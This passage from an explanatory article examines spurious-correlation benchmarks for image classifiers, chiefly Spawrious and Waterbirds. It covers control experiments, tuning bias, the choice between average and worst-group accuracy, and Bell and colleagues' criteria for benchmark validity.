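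This might partly explain why AutoBackSwap has a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds without minority groups but averages only 78.3% on the many-to-many splits of Spawrious. A pasted bird looks the same on any background. Four similar breeds may also be harder to tell apart than two broad kinds of bird.

### Which controls would settle it?

Two experiments could distinguish these explanations for a low score. The first would train a network on all 24 combinations in equal numbers and test it on new images from the original test groups. With 1,056 images per group, the training set would have the same 25,344 images as an ordinary split. The network's test accuracy would estimate the best score to expect when the training data has no correlation. The second experiment would test the original classifier on the test dogs placed against a plain grey background.

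| Explanation for the low score | Accuracy after training on all 24 combinations | Accuracy of the original classifier on grey |
|---|---|---|
| The background misled the classifier | high | rises |
| The generator drew some dogs unclearly | stays low | stays low |
| The classifier learned a change in the dogs themselves | high | stays low |

Grey backgrounds are also unfamiliar to the network, so a small rise in the second experiment would be hard to interpret. Training the comparison network on grey backgrounds as well would make the result easier to interpret.

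Researchers could also paint out the dog and classify what is left. If the original classifier still predicts "labrador" for an empty snowfield, it must have linked snow with labradors. A new classifier, trained on dog-free pictures from all 24 groups, should score 25%. A higher score would mean that the generator adds breed-specific details to the scenery, such as a garden fence behind the corgis. AutoBackSwap already produces pictures without dogs as an intermediate step, though a leftover paw or an oddly filled hole could reveal the breed.

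A fourth control is to generate the same breeds and places with a second model. If the methods ranked in the same order and the same groups stayed difficult, quirks of Stable Diffusion v1.4 would be unlikely to explain the results. This would take 6,144 images at 256 per group, the number Roder and Schweighofer used for vehicles. Their vehicle dataset uses another generator, but it differs in too many other ways to isolate the generator's effect.

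Lynch and colleagues include none of these controls in their main experiments, and Roder and Schweighofer don't report them for Spawrious either. The closest equivalents use other data. For example, Xiao and colleagues ran tests on ImageNet pictures without their objects, and Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds.

### Did the choice of splits and settings favour some methods?

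Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly ERM performed, which could make other methods look better than they are. If a teacher builds an exam from questions one student got wrong, equally able students will tend to outscore that student. The published scores show little sign of this, because other methods' leads over ERM aren't consistently largest on the hard splits.

They do show another pattern, which involves O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard, the two splits used for tuning. With a ResNet18, three methods clearly beat ERM on average. These are their leads in percentage points:

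| Method | O2O-Easy (tuned) | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 11.7 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| CausIRL | 12.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 |
| MMD-AAE | 10.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

For each kind of correlation, each method's lead is largest on the split used for tuning. Part of the three methods' advantage may therefore depend on settings that suit those two splits. This isn't strong evidence, because some of the differences are tiny and the methods work in similar ways. Roder and Schweighofer tuned on O2O-Easy alone. This could put some methods at a disadvantage on the many-to-many splits, which have no shared background.

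Tuning separately for each split might not solve the problem, because the validation images may not contain the groups that matter. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on small datasets whose validation images had the same strong correlation as the training images. They concluded that the shortage of minority images made the choice of settings and models unreliable. For example, if a minority group has ten images and the accuracy on them is near 50%, the standard error of that accuracy is about 16 percentage points. A many-to-many split of Spawrious has no minority images for validation unless a researcher takes some from the test groups.

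A cleaner test would fix every method's settings first and then draw new splits at random. The existing images allow thousands of one-to-one splits that nobody has used for tuning.

### Does the choice of metric change the result?

Lynch and colleagues reported only average accuracy in 2023, while later studies also give worst-group accuracy. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. On Spurious Vehicles, Roder and Schweighofer found that DFR had a much higher average accuracy than ERM (54.9% vs. 37.9%) but a slightly lower worst-group accuracy (9.2% vs. 9.5%). On O2O-Easy, AutoBackSwap had a higher average accuracy than GroupDRO (95.8% vs. 95.1%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (88.9% vs. 91.9%).

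Average accuracy can hide one very bad group, as in the cows-and-camels example, but a very low worst-group accuracy may come from a strong preference for some classes rather than from use of the background. A classifier that answers "corgi" for every picture has a worst-group accuracy of zero without using the background.

The number of groups also affects worst-group accuracy. A one-to-one test has four groups and a many-to-many test has eight. Suppose the group accuracies in both tests vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of four will typically be about 10 points below the average, and the lowest of eight about 14 points below. A many-to-many test will therefore tend to have lower worst-group accuracy even if its pictures are no harder. The simplest remedy is to publish the accuracy of every group, along with in-distribution accuracy.

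### Why do the rankings differ from those on Waterbirds?

Roder and Schweighofer also trained their methods on Waterbirds, first with the full training set and then without its 240 minority images, which make up 5% of it. The test images were the same both times. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Full training set | Without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
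| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

DFR fell from second place to last. The obvious cause is the loss of the minority groups, which DFR needs to balance its data. Reusing settings tuned on the full set may have added to the drop. The number of classes can't explain it, and neither can realism, since the birds looked equally pasted onto their backgrounds in both experiments.

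The same factor helps to explain how the rankings on Spawrious compare with those on Waterbirds. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the methods in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the worst-group accuracies of the six methods that don't use masks, the values are:

| | Waterbirds, full training set | Waterbirds without minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 0.60 | 0.20 |
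| Spawrious, many-to-many | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The one-to-one splits, in which the shared background partly breaks the correlation, agree better with the full Waterbirds. The many-to-many splits have no images that break the correlation, and they agree better with the version of Waterbirds that also lacks such images. Six methods are too few to make any of these values reliable, and ERM and CORAL are almost tied on the many-to-many splits. Still, one would expect this pattern if the presence of minority groups mattered more than how the images were made.

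The arrangement of the classes probably affects the scores. When Waterbirds has no minority groups, a network can classify every training image by its background without learning anything about birds. On Spawrious's many-to-many splits, the background alone is enough to classify only half the training images. That may be why ERM averages 68.4% accuracy on this version of Waterbirds and 82.8% on the many-to-many splits, even though a classifier that uses only the background would do worse on the Spawrious test.

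CLIP's scores need another explanation, because it isn't trained on either benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy averages 84.8% on Spawrious but is only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Waterbirds should have been easier because it has fewer classes, so a random guess is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on Spawrious.

Roder and Schweighofer again point to the pretraining data, since waterbirds, unlike the dog breeds, have a typical setting. The class names may also contribute. CLIP compared each picture with "landbird" and "waterbird", which are much less common words than "corgi", and a picture of a lake may match "waterbird" whatever bird is in it. Researchers could test this by having CLIP choose among species names such as "mallard" and then sorting its answers into the two classes.

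The pasted look of the birds could also lower CLIP's accuracy, but there is some evidence that backgrounds matter more, at least for another model. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 70.6% on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background, and Roder and Schweighofer say that its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction. An instruction about backgrounds shouldn't help the model with the odd edges around the pasted birds.

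Researchers could measure the effect of realism directly by cutting out the Spawrious dogs and pasting them onto other Spawrious scenes, keeping the same breeds, places and group sizes. Any change in the ranking between the two versions would then come from how the pictures were made.

### What makes a benchmark valid?

Benchmarks other than Spawrious also disagree with each other. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was the second worst on NICO++. Saturation doesn't explain this disagreement, because scores varied about equally on both benchmarks, with standard deviations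 of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: a network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. The measure is the standard deviation across methods.
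- Convergent validity: a benchmark should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. They train one network with ERM and another with its images reweighted by group size. They then compare how much probability the two networks give to the correct labels Y of the images X in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted) / P(Y | X, ERM) ].

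A high K means that reweighting helps a lot, which is taken as a sign that the spurious correlation makes the task difficult. K rose when the correlation in Waterbirds was strengthened and fell when noise replaced the backgrounds. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds built with urban and rural scenes, had the same K as the original.

Convergent validity is measured by plotting a benchmark's agreement with each of the others against their difference in K. A steep fall in agreement as that difference grows counts as success, and the table shows how steeply it falls.

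| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | passes |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | passes |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | passes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | passes |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | passes |
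| ColorMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | passes |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | passes |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | fails the third |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | fails the third |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | fails all three |

NICO++ also counts as valid. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with a correlated attribute (Asia or Europe) that a network can hardly detect, and it failed as intended. ImageNetBG uses ordinary photographs from ImageNet-9, and the version they tested has no background labels. Its groups are just the classes, so its failure is weak evidence about benchmarks that do label the background. The margin between passing and failing is also sometimes narrow. MetaShift's discriminative power is 2.95 and ImageNetBG's is 2.16.

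They advise users to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. The advice led to the best result on five of them, counting one tie. But on average it beat using GroupDRO everywhere, the choice suggested by averaging all the benchmarks, by only about 0.3 points. It did about 0.5 points worse on average than ReSample, the best method on the valid benchmarks, mainly because it scored 7.7 points lower on MetaShift. Excluding invalid benchmarks before averaging has somewhat better support, since that favors ReSample, which beat GroupDRO on six of nine datasets.

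Bell and colleagues cite Spawrious but didn't test it. Published replies to their criticism are hard to find. Other results suggest Spawrious would meet the first two requirements. On O2O-Medium, the ERM scores from Roder and Schweighofer imply a standard deviation of at least 27 points across the four groups. On M2M-Hard, the worst-group accuracies of ERM, DFR, AFR, GroupDRO and CORAL have a standard deviation of about 5 points, close to the value for Waterbirds.

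The third requirement is a problem for the many-to-many splits. All their training groups are the same size, so reweighting changes nothing and K should be about zero, apart from random variation between training runs. By this measure the spurious correlation hardly affects the task, even though ERM gets nearly half the images in the worst group wrong on two of the three splits. The closest valid benchmark would be MetaShift, where the best method was ReSample, which draws images from smaller groups more often. On a many-to-many split, ReSample is the same as ERM.

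K measures how much reweighting helps, so it can't detect a correlation that reweighting can't fix. If someone choosing a method has no minority groups in their training data, a many-to-many split or Waterbirds without its minority images is therefore a better guide than the benchmark with the closest K.
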